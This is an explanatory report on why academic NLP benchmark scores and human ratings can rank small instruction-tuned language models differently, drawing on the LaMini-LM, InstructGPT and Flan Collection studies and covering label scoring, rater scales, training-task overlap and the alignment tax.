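# Why academic NLP benchmark scores can diverge from human ratings of small instruction-tuned language models

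## What do academic benchmarks and human raters each measure?

Developers who release a small language model usually publish its accuracy on academic natural language processing (NLP) benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. Some developers also ask people to rate the model's written answers to everyday requests. The two methods can rank the same models differently, and a round of training that improves one result can worsen the other.

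### Small instruction-tuned models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably carry out a request. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), a pretrained model that was asked to translate "The dog runs" into French continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

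Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of instructions and responses, meant to make a model follow instructions, including ones unlike those in the training pairs. Wei and colleagues rewrote 62 existing NLP datasets as instructions, using ten hand-written templates for each dataset. For *LaMini-LM*, Wu, Waheed and colleagues (2023) collected 2.58 million instructions, some from existing sets and some newly generated, and had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo write the responses. They then trained a family of models on these pairs, ranging from 61 million to 7 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

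In this report, a "small" language model is one with up to about 10 billion parameters, though there is no agreed limit. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, cite papers with upper limits of 5, 9 and 30 billion. They study a "tiny" class below about 3 billion, since those models fit comfortably in the 8 GB of memory common on phones and laptop graphics cards. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, define a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one person. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, also use 10 billion as the limit for 2026.

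### Benchmarks with fixed labels

Many of the academic tests are classification benchmarks, in which each item has one correct label from a short list. Two common tasks are natural language inference (NLI) and sentiment analysis. In NLI, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label indicates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In sentiment analysis, the label indicates whether a text is positive or negative. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes both in its collection of nine English tasks. The NLI item below comes from GLUE's diagnostic set, and the sentiment item comes from *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023).

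| Task | Text | Permitted labels | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Premise: "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying." Hypothesis: "I have never seen a hummingbird." | entailment, neutral, contradiction | neutral |
| Sentiment | "I would like to buy it again." | positive, negative | positive |

The NLI item is harder than it looks. For someone who has seen hummingbirds only in flight, the premise is true and the hypothesis is false, so the premise does not entail the hypothesis. If the two sentences were swapped, the correct label would be entailment.

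Fixed labels let a simple program mark the answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that marking is harder without them because people can put one idea into many different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman and colleagues maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, which Wu and colleagues used for their 15 academic tasks.

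The usual procedure is label scoring, in which the model never writes an answer at all:

1. The program turns the item into a prompt, $x$. For NLI this contains the premise, the hypothesis and a question about how they relate, often with the permitted labels listed at the end.
2. It appends each permitted label $y$ to the prompt in turn and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the label, given everything before that token. Adding the logarithms gives a score for the whole label: $\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$.
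3. It takes the label with the highest score as the model's answer.
4. It compares that label with the correct one. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two match.

Suppose, for illustration, that after the hummingbird prompt a model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.05, "entailment" 0.03 and "contradiction" 0.01. The program records "neutral", the most probable of the three, and marks the item correct, although 91% of the model's probability lay on other continuations and nobody knows what it would have written freely. Wei and colleagues describe a related flaw. If there are many ways of saying "yes", they split the probability, and this alone can make the exact word "yes" less probable than "no". They addressed this by listing the options in the prompt to show the model which wordings are permitted.

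When the options are sentences of different lengths, each extra token lowers an option's total score. Evaluators therefore often divide each option's score by its length in tokens or bytes before comparing them, and call the result length-normalised accuracy. Wu and colleagues did this for five of their 15 tasks and used plain accuracy for NLI and sentiment.

Small differences in this procedure can change the result a lot. Sood and Savelka tested open Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba without extra training. On the science questions of a benchmark called ARC-Challenge, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters and 39.9% when they compared those of the full answer texts. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did better with full texts on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible ending for a short passage. It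 scored 36.3% with full texts and 25.6% with letters, which is about what guessing gives with four options. Biderman and colleagues found that one change of prompt style on ARC-Challenge raised Mistral-7B from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B from 40.2% to 25.9%. Two models' accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if the evaluator scored both in the same way.

### Ratings of open-ended answers

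An open-ended instruction has many acceptable answers, so there is no answer key to check a reply against. Wu and colleagues illustrate their grading guide with a request to list the pros and cons of "Implementing a Remote Working Policy". Their raters graded each answer from A to D, and the guide includes a sample answer for each grade.

The sample D answer only repeats the policy's name. The sample C is on topic but consists of jumbled sentence fragments, one with a nonexistent word. A B is for an acceptable answer with minor faults, such as following only part of the instruction, and the sample B lists several advantages but no drawbacks. An A requires an answer that the rater personally finds valid and satisfying, even if the format is unexpected. The sample A covers both advantages and drawbacks in a paragraph instead of a list, and gets an A despite a clause about workers "constantly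 recharging into each other's networks". The scale is therefore fairly lenient at the top and explicitly subjective.

Eight people outside the research team used this scale to rate several models' answers to 114 instructions. For each instruction, one person rated all the answers without knowing which model had written which, so a strict rater was equally strict with every model.

Other evaluators show the rater two answers to the same instruction and ask which is better. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues did this with prompts such as "How do I make minestrone soup?" and a request to make a curt note about a parking space sound friendlier. One answer came from a version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat and the other from gpt-3.5. Raters compared them on a scale from 1 (Llama much better) to 7 (gpt-3.5 much better), and the researchers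 averaged the ratings of at least three people for each pair. Many evaluators ignore how strong the preference is and report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's answer. A win rate depends on the opponent, so winning 40% of comparisons against a strong model may be a better result than winning 60% against a weak one.

Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, evaluators often use another language model as the judge instead. The judge receives the instruction, one or two answers, and a description of what to look for, then grades an answer or chooses between the two. Evaluators can compute a win rate from its choices just as they would from a person's, so it is easy to forget that no person was involved. Biderman and colleagues warn that both model judges and human raters can be biased.

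A label-scoring program checks whether the model gives one short string a higher probability than two or three others. A human rater reads a whole text that the model wrote, which can have faults that a label cannot, such as skipping half the request, inventing facts or failing to make sense.

The two kinds of test often cover different subjects as well. Wu and colleagues describe their 15 benchmark tasks as "academic-oriented classification", and when they chose instructions for the raters, they removed any that the benchmarks already covered, including NLI and sentiment analysis. If a model's results differ between two such tests, the cause may be the form of the answer, the subject matter or both.

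### What counts as divergence

An accuracy of 61% and a win rate of 45% sit on different scales, and it means nothing to say that one is higher than the other. A comparison needs several models, or one model at two stages of its training. Two measures diverge if

- they rank the same models differently, or
- they fail to move together when a developer retrains a model, so that one rises while the other falls or stays where it was.

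The differences also have to be larger than chance would produce. RTE, one of the NLI sets that Wu and colleagues used, has only 277 items. A model that would get 65% right in the long run can easily score 60% or 70% on a set of that size, so a reversal that rests on two points of RTE accuracy could easily be due to chance. So could a difference of a few grades over 114 instructions.

With more than a handful of models, it helps to express the agreement between benchmark scores and human ratings as a single number, the correlation. It is close to +1 if models with high scores also have high ratings, close to −1 if they have low ratings, and near 0 if the scores don't help predict the ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate it in three ways. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores and ratings fit a straight line. Spearman's uses ranks instead of the numbers themselves,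 so only the order counts. Kendall's is the share of model pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four models make six pairs, so if the measures agree on five and disagree on one, Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Correlations over so few models should be treated with caution, because two unrelated rankings of four models will match exactly by chance one time in 24. Model size can also affect the correlation. Larger models tend to do better on both kinds of test, as Wu and colleagues observed in their own results, so the correlation can be high across a wide range of sizes even if a particular kind of tuning raises accuracy and lowers ratings.

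A model can have high accuracy but poor human ratings, or it can earn good ratings while its accuracy stays flat or falls. Wu and colleagues found both patterns in Flan-T5, a model family that Google had instruction-tuned on a large collection of academic datasets. The 783-million-parameter version averaged 66.3% accuracy over the 15 tasks but did poorly on the open-ended instructions. When they tuned it further on their own instruction set, it did better on those instructions, but its average accuracy fell to 60.8%.

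## What happened when the same small models were tested both ways?

The Flan-T5 example comes from *LaMini-LM*, which Wu and colleagues released in 2023 and revised for a conference in March 2024. They evaluated the same models with both NLP benchmarks and human ratings, in some cases before and after tuning.

### The models and the training data

Wu and colleagues trained existing models on the same 2.58 million pairs of instructions and responses. T5 and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoder models, where one part of the network reads the whole prompt and another writes the answer. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Cerebras-GPT are decoder-only models, where a single network does both, one token after another. The team tuned 15 models from these five families, ranging from 61 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They also tuned two larger decoder-only models, GPT-J (6 billion) and LLaMA (7 billion), but for only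 about half as long because they had limited computing resources.

Each tuned model's name begins with "LaMini", so LaMini-Flan-T5 is Flan-T5 after further training on this data. For an outside comparison, the team used Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers had made by tuning LLaMA-7B on about 50,000 pairs.

Just under a quarter of the LaMini instructions are everyday requests, such as "What are some things you can do to de-stress?" Some of these come from Alpaca. For the others, the team gave gpt-3.5-turbo three examples from Self-Instruct, an earlier project in which a language model expanded a small set of sample tasks, and asked for 20 similar ones. In about half of these cases, they also supplied random Wikipedia topics to make the requests more varied. The remaining instructions are academic and come from P3 and FLAN, two collections of NLP datasets rewritten as instructions, or from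 gpt-3.5-turbo's imitations of them.

| Source of the instructions | Pairs | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| New requests modelled on Self-Instruct | 550,000 | 64 |
| Alpaca | 50,000 | 55 |
| P3 and FLAN | 1,390,000 | 23 |
| New instructions modelled on P3 and FLAN | 590,000 | 25 |

The team had gpt-3.5-turbo write all the answers, including those to the academic instructions, and told it to be as concise as possible. Where a FLAN dataset supplied a one-word label, the LaMini pair contains gpt-3.5-turbo's reply instead, whether or not it was correct.

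Flan-T5's further training therefore mixed academic and conversational data rather than simply switching from one to the other. More than three quarters of the pairs are academic in origin, but the everyday requests have longer answers and account for about 45% of the answer text.

### How the researchers ran the two tests

The 15 academic tasks consist of

- five sets of multiple-choice questions
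- three NLI sets: RTE and two test sets from MultiNLI, a much larger collection
- two tests of working out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to
- one test each of sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, word meaning in context, sentence completion and finding an answer in a passage.

A model's overall figure is the unweighted average of its 15 scores. RTE's 277 items therefore count as much as HellaSwag's 10,042, and NLI makes up a fifth of the total.

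The average covers so many test items that its standard error is only about 0.4 points, so a gap of more than about 1.2 points between two models is unlikely to come from the choice of items alone. That calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs. The same model trained twice on the same data can score somewhat differently, and Wu and colleagues report one run per model.

The instructions for the human test came from a set of 252 that the Self-Instruct researchers had written to resemble what users ask of 71 common applications. Keeping at most two per application and dropping those that overlapped with the academic tasks left 114. Each rater graded the answers to about 15 of them. All the raters had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they may not be typical of the people who use small models.

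### Flan-T5 before and after further tuning

Before the LaMini training, the 783-million-parameter Flan-T5 had the highest average accuracy of any model in the study, at 66.3%. Alpaca-7B scored 62.3% and the tuned LLaMA scored 65.7%, though both are about nine times its size. But Wu and colleagues report that Flan-T5 did poorly on the user-oriented instructions until the LaMini training, which lowered its average accuracy to 60.8%.

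Its scores fell most on the NLI sets. Its RTE score fell from 87.4% to 65.0%, or about 62 fewer correct answers out of 277, and its score on the main MultiNLI test set fell from 72.4% to 61.4%. Neither fall could plausibly be due to the choice of items. The three NLI sets together account for more than half of the fall in the average.

This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the model's size, architecture and pretraining are the same before and after. The further training must therefore have caused the changes in both results. A developer who used only the 15 tasks to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that raters liked less.

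It's less clear how general the fall in accuracy is. Accuracy barely changed for the 248-million-parameter Flan-T5 (59.7% to 58.9%) and the 77-million-parameter version (51.1% to 51.3%). After tuning, the largest version also did worse on MultiNLI than the middle one, 61.4% against 66.6%, although larger models usually do better. Some of its drop in accuracy may therefore be specific to that training run, or to how label scoring works with that model.

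In the other families, the LaMini data raised the average of every model except the smallest GPT-Neo, which fell from 47.2% to 46.2%. The table below gives the average for the largest model in each family.

| Starting model | Parameters | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 783 million | 66.3 | 60.8 | −5.5 |
| T5 | 738 million | 52.9 | 56.8 | +3.9 |
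| Cerebras-GPT | 1.3 billion | 49.7 | 55.4 | +5.7 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 54.6 | 59.0 | +4.4 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 53.0 | 63.0 | +10.0 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 58.3 | 64.7 | +6.4 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 58.3 | 65.7 | +7.4 |

Flan-T5, where the two measures diverged, was the only one of these models that a developer had already instruction-tuned, so its benchmark scores probably had further to fall. T5's original training had also included some labelled academic datasets. Its RTE accuracy fell from 79.8% to 57.0%, but large gains on sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection more than made up for that. Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning on their data generally improved both academic results and human grades.

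### Comparisons between different models

The two tests also give conflicting results for some pairs of models that differ in more than their tuning. The grades in the table below are relative, and "about equal" covers pairs that Wu and colleagues call comparable or competitive. LaMini-GPT is their tuned version of GPT-2.

| Models compared | Average accuracy (%) | Human grades |
|---|---|---|
| LaMini-T5 (738 million) and Alpaca (7 billion) | 56.8 and 62.3 | LaMini-T5 better |
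| LaMini-Flan-T5 (783 million) and Alpaca (7 billion) | 60.8 and 62.3 | LaMini-Flan-T5 better |
| LaMini-T5 (738 million) and LaMini-Flan-T5 (783 million) | 56.8 and 60.8 | about equal |
| LaMini-T5 (223 million) and LaMini-GPT (1.5 billion) | 55.8 and 63.0 | about equal |
| LaMini-GPT (774 million) and LaMini-Cerebras (1.3 billion) | 60.8 and 55.4 | LaMini-GPT better |

The claim that the two smaller models did better than Alpaca in the human evaluation comes from *Efficient and inclusive NLP* (2024), an article by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the team worked. In it, Alham Fikri Aji, one of the researchers, describes the main finding more cautiously, as "a similar level of performance" from models about a tenth of the size. Even by his description, human ratings and benchmark scores diverge, because LaMini-T5 is 5.5 points behind Alpaca in accuracy.

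The two tests agree in the last row. Both models there are decoder-only and were tuned on the same data, and the smaller one did better both on the academic tasks and with raters. In each of the other rows, a tuned T5 or Flan-T5 did better with raters than its accuracy would suggest.

The encoder-decoder architecture may partly explain that pattern, and Wu and colleagues recommend exploring it further. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the original Flan-T5 has the same architecture and did poorly with raters.

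Prompt format may also affect comparisons between the two architectures. Wu and colleagues say on their project page that they added text around the benchmark prompts for decoder-only models. Prompt style alone can change a score a lot, so differences of four or five points between a T5 model and a GPT model are weaker evidence than the change in Flan-T5.

### What the grades reflected

Two sets of sample answers suggest what the raters were responding to. One instruction was to write study notes and key points on the history of the USA. Alpaca-7B produced only a title and got a D. LaMini-Flan-T5 and LaMini-T5 each wrote notes and got a B, despite serious mistakes in both. LaMini-Flan-T5 attributed the European colonisation of America to Native Americans, and LaMini-T5 dated American independence to April 1787.

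Another instruction was to write a short description of *The Witcher*, a 2019 television series. Alpaca-7B's description was accurate and got an A. LaMini-Flan-T5 described the series as a German crime drama directed by Christopher Nolan, and LaMini-T5 described it as a film about a former witch. Both descriptions got a C.

In the first case, the raters gave credit for attempting the task and were lenient about facts. In the second, every model attempted the task, and accuracy determined the ranking. The A–D scale combines attempting the task and accuracy in one grade, so a model can earn better grades by making a real attempt more often, without any gain in knowledge. Label scoring does not test whether a model attempts the task, because it always yields an answer.

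The human test, however, covered reasoning as well as style. While running it, Wu and colleagues noticed that their tuned models did badly on coding, mathematics and instructions that needed logical reasoning.

### Which training data raised accuracy

Wu and colleagues tuned separate copies of the 738-million-parameter T5 on different parts of their data, then ran the 15 academic tasks again to find out which part mattered.

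| Data used to tune T5 (738 million) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9 |
| Alpaca, with its original answers | 50.8 |
| Alpaca's instructions, with new answers from gpt-3.5-turbo | 56.2 |
| P3 | 57.3 |
| FLAN | 58.1 |
| All the LaMini data | 56.8 |

The two academic collections gave the highest scores, and the original Alpaca data left the model slightly worse than it was without tuning. Wu and colleagues associate academic instructions with better benchmark results, and Self-Instruct-style data, such as Alpaca's, with better human grades.

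The Alpaca results complicate the first half of that conclusion. Alpaca's original answers came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Replacing them with gpt-3.5-turbo's answers to the same instructions raised the average by 5.4 points. Switching to FLAN's instructions, again with answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, added another 1.9 points. Everyday requests with good answers gave T5 well over half of the improvement it got from FLAN. The type of instruction seems to matter for accuracy, but the source of the answers mattered more in this experiment.

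The claim that everyday requests improve human grades has less support, because nobody graded the answers of these separate copies. The evidence comes from the fully tuned models, which were trained on all the data at once. LaMini-Flan-T5 might have improved because of the everyday requests, because gpt-3.5-turbo had written longer and better answers even to the academic instructions, or because of the additional training.

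A direct test would tune some copies of a model on academic instructions and others on an equal number of everyday instructions, with one model writing the training responses for both sets. The same raters would then grade all the copies' answers. If the copies trained on everyday instructions got higher ratings but lower benchmark accuracy, that would establish the trade-off the LaMini results only suggest.

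### Other explanations for the gap

The choice of test instructions probably widened the gap. Wu and colleagues left NLI, sentiment analysis and summarisation out of the human test, and these were the tasks Flan-T5 had been trained on most. Raters might have rated it higher if some of them had been included. The results show that skill at the academic tasks did not carry over to different requests, but they do not show that people and benchmarks would disagree about the same task.

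The human test also resembles part of the training data. Its 114 instructions come from the Self-Instruct project, as do the examples that gpt-3.5-turbo imitated when it wrote the everyday requests. Alpaca's instructions also derive from that project. A model tuned on such data was trained on requests similar to those in the test, much as Flan-T5 was trained on tasks similar to the benchmarks. Each test may therefore favour the models whose training most resembled it, and a human test made up of, say, customer emails could produce a different ranking.

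The grades are also uncertain because only one person graded the answers to each instruction, so the study can't show how often two raters would have agreed. Having the same person grade every model's answer to an instruction evens out differences in strictness, but not in taste. A rater who dislikes very short answers would mark down a terse model on all 15 or so of their instructions, and the 114 grades for each model reflect the preferences of only eight people. Those preferences alone seem unlikely to have produced Flan-T5's poor result, which Wu and colleagues treat as a clear weakness, but they could easily reverse the order of two models with similar grades.

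Larger models tended to do better on both tests. The tuned GPT-2 models, for example, averaged 50.6% on the academic tasks at 124 million parameters, 60.8% at 774 million and 63.0% at 1.5 billion. Someone choosing between a very small model and a much larger one from the same family would probably reach the same decision with either test. The disagreements arise between models with different architectures or tuning data, as is often the case when a developer compares small models from several sources.

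### A later study of models tuned alike

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also gave the same models both kinds of test, but chose the models very differently. They used four Llama 2 Chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, so only the 7-billion-parameter model is small in the sense used here. On most benchmarks, models with higher scores also received higher human ratings.

This is consistent with the LaMini results. Meta tuned the four models in much the same way, and they differ mainly in size. Larger models also tended to score higher on both measures in the LaMini study. Unlike Flan-T5, none of the four was trained heavily on academic tasks and only a little on open-ended requests, so comparing them can't show whether such training would raise a model's benchmark scores without improving its answers to users.

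## Why does tuning on academic tasks not produce answers people prefer?

In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained copies of one model on different kinds of data and had people compare the answers. Academic data improved the answers, but a much smaller set of examples written for ordinary requests improved them far more.

### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a pretrained model in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They turned it into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

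1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The team tuned GPT-3 on these answers, which is ordinary instruction tuning. The result is the supervised baseline.
2. Contractors ranked several model answers to each of a further set of prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer.
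3. The tuned model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the tuned model towards higher scores.

For comparison, the team tuned two more copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on academic data, one on FLAN and the other on the training data for T0. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) had tuned T0 on datasets from the P3 collection in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. The versions the team chose for the human test had each been trained on about 900,000 examples. The reward model's scores for the FLAN copy had levelled off after about 400,000, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

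Raters compared each model's answers with those of the supervised baseline. InstructGPT won 73.4% of these comparisons, the FLAN copy 29.8% and the T0 copy 26.8%. All of these models, including the baseline, had 175 billion parameters, so small size can't explain why the FLAN and T0 copies did badly.

InstructGPT was trained on people's preferences and the two copies tuned on academic tasks were not, so its lead over them doesn't isolate the effect of academic data. The supervised baseline is a fairer comparison because, like the academic copies, it was trained only on example answers. Raters still preferred it to either academic copy about 70% of the time, although the academic copies were trained on roughly 70 times as many examples. But some of the baseline's training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, though from different customers, which gave it an advantage.

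Both copies of GPT-3 tuned on academic tasks still scored higher than plain GPT-3 on a quality scale from 1 to 7. They scored about the same as GPT-3 given a carefully chosen set of worked examples before each request.

In the same study, raters preferred the answers of the small 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the worked examples. Yet the small model did worse on nearly all the academic tests. With a few solved items in the prompt, it scored 55.9% on HellaSwag against GPT-3's 79.1%, and 83.8% on sentiment analysis against 94.4%.

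### What people ask for

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the academic copies' poor results. The first is that researchers build public NLP datasets around tasks that a program can mark, and these are a small part of what people ask for. Contractors sorted the customers' prompts by type:

| Type of request | Share of prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Generation, such as writing a story | 45.6 |
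| Open question answering | 12.4 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2 |
| Chat | 8.4 |
| Rewriting | 6.6 |
| Summarisation | 4.2 |
| Classification | 3.5 |
| Other | 3.5 |
| Closed question answering | 2.6 |
| Extracting information | 1.9 |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering together make up about 18%. A model tuned mostly on classification and question answering gets little training in generation and brainstorming.

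The second reason is that academic datasets are less varied than customers' requests. A dataset may have many thousands of items, but they all pose the same kind of problem. Templates like those of Wei and colleagues vary the wording of the question without changing the task much. Customers' requests differ in subject, purpose, tone and length.

The 2022 figures come from an unusual group of users, people who typed prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. They leave out requests from customers' finished products. A company that uses a model to sort thousands of emails a day would do so through its own software, so 3.5% may understate how much classification people wanted. For much of the project, customers had to join a waiting list, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees.

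More recent data covers far more people. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI released in October 2026. A language model had sorted a million consumer ChatGPT messages from each month by topic. The sample excludes business accounts, users under 18 and people who had opted out of having their data used for training.

| Topic | July 2024 (%) | September 2026 (%) |
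|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| Writing, including editing, translation and summaries | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Images and other media | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Help with programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5 | 4.6 |

Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that looking things up accounts for about another fifth of messages, roughly the same share as writing. *How People Use ChatGPT*, an earlier study by OpenAI and university economists (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), found that practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a separate panel of American adults shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten.

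OpenAI's 2022 and 2026 categories don't match, so comparing them doesn't show how much any one type of request has grown. But the newer figures show that people now use ChatGPT less for writing and more for advice and facts. This complicates the original argument a little, because accuracy matters more for these requests and some academic benchmarks test factual knowledge. The answers are still free text, though, and a person asking about a rash needs a clear explanation as well as a correct one. NLI is still very different from any of the large categories.

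These figures are also for a general assistant, whereas many small models do one narrow job inside another program. If that job is sorting emails into five folders, nearly every request is classification, and academic tuning may suit the model well.

### Short answers in the training data

Academic training examples also tend to have very short answers. In one P3 template that Sanh and colleagues describe, the prompt for an NLI item asks whether the second sentence is true if the first is. The target, the text the model learns to produce, is just "yes", "maybe" or "no".

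Tuning raises $\log P(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the target $y$ given the prompt $x$. This is a sum over the target's tokens, and label scoring uses the same sum for the label, so tuning directly improves what the benchmark measures. For an NLI item, the sum may have only two terms, one for the label and one for the marker that ends the answer. The model therefore becomes more likely to give the right label and stop straight after it. These examples don't train it to write a second sentence, keep a list consistent or cover both halves of a request.

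Academic collections contain some longer text as well as labels. FLAN includes translation and other tasks with longer answers, and Wei and colleagues added some templates that reverse a task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review is positive. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger set of 1,836 tasks used to tune Flan-T5. That set also includes dialogue and examples with written-out reasoning. The LaMini raters still rated Flan-T5 poorly, so a limited amount of longer text was not enough to produce answers they preferred.

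The evidence that short answers are a cause is weaker than the evidence about the mix of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues don't list short answers among their reasons, and academic tasks usually come with short target answers, so the two effects are hard to separate. The LaMini study doesn't separate them either, because nobody rated the copies tuned on academic instructions alone. A better experiment would be to tune two copies of a model on the same academic questions, one with bare labels and the other with full explanations, and have people rate both.

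### Practice on the benchmark's own tasks

Academic tuning can also raise benchmark scores by training the model on the same tasks that the benchmarks test. Evaluators call a test "zero-shot" if the prompt contains no solved examples, but the model may still have seen thousands of solved examples of the same task during tuning.

Wei and colleagues guarded against this when they tested their 137-billion-parameter model, also called FLAN. They grouped their datasets by task and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset in its group. To test NLI, they trained a separate version without any NLI data. They also excluded paraphrase detection data from that version because they considered the task too similar to NLI.

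Sanh and colleagues were similarly strict with T0, which has 11 billion parameters. They left out all NLI datasets, partly to see whether a model could do the task without training on it, as most people can. They also left out sentence completion in case it was too close to NLI. They trained a later version, T0++, on most of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, but still left out its NLI datasets.

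Flan-T5's training included four NLI sets and four question-answering sets, which Longpre and colleagues label "Held-In". It also included the original FLAN collection, which contains RTE. Flan-T5's 87.4% on RTE in the LaMini study was therefore a score on a task it had been trained on, even though the test was zero-shot. This doesn't mean the model had seen the 277 test items. Training on other items from the same dataset would be enough to teach it the format and the usual kinds of sentence pair.

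An experiment by Longpre and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much training on familiar tasks raises scores on them. They tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on several sources of data, then repeated the tuning without the original FLAN collection. Average accuracy fell from 64.9% to 55.3% on the eight Held-In sets, but only from 47.3% to 45.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that was not in the training data. The drop on the Held-In sets was about six times as large. Some of the remaining sources may have contained tasks similar to those removed, in which case the true effect of training on familiar tasks is larger.

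Tuning on academic tasks can also teach a skill that carries over to a new academic task. T0 wasn't tuned on NLI, yet it did much better on it than the same T5 model did before tuning. But Flan-T5 was tuned on NLI, so comparing its RTE score with that of a model never trained on NLI partly measures the effect of that training. The training is little help with a request for study notes, so a human rating of the notes won't reflect it.

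### Benchmark losses after training on human feedback

Training for human preferences can push the two measures apart from the other side, by lowering accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO training made GPT-3 worse at several academic tasks:

- SQuAD, which asks for an answer from a passage, or for a statement that the passage doesn't contain one
- DROP, which asks questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic on the facts in a passage
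- HellaSwag
- translation from French to English.

They call such losses an "alignment tax". To reduce them, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the PPO training. In simplified form, the training then tries to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log \pi(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for its answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the supervised model from before PPO. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from $\pi_0$. In the third term, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, so this term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary writing well. The weights of the second and third terms are $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and setting $\gamma = 0$ gives plain PPO.

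The table gives results for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt. InstructGPT is the version in the last column.

| Test | GPT-3 | After plain PPO | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 55.0 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
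| Sentiment analysis (accuracy, %) | 84.2 | 79.4 | 83.8 |
| RTE (accuracy, %) | 58.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 |

F1 and BLEU both measure how far the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The extra text undid nearly all the loss on SQuAD and more than half of the loss on translation. The RTE differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The 175-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern on SQuAD, where its score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 and rose to 69.9 with the extra text.

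Adding pretraining text to PPO helped less when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 52.0 on SQuAD, and PPO lowered the score to about 45 with or without the pretraining text. Even raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not fully restore the scores, and it made the answers much worse according to the reward model.

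Some of the loss may come from how the tests mark answers. F1 combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. One DROP question asks which age group in a city was the second largest, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is right, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 is 0.6 instead of 1. Training on human feedback might teach a model to answer in sentences, which would lower its F1 without making it less accurate. This effect can't explain the fall on HellaSwag, where the model chooses between given endings.

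Training on human feedback raised some classification scores. With no solved examples in the prompt, plain PPO raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 56.3% to 70.4% on RTE and from 89.8% to 92.0% on sentiment analysis. The alignment tax is therefore a poor general explanation for low NLI or sentiment scores.

Adding the pretraining text made little difference to raters' preferences. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, SQuAD performance rose by 10 points while human ratings stayed about the same. Developers could recover most of the lost accuracy this way without making the answers less popular.

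### Tuning on both kinds of data

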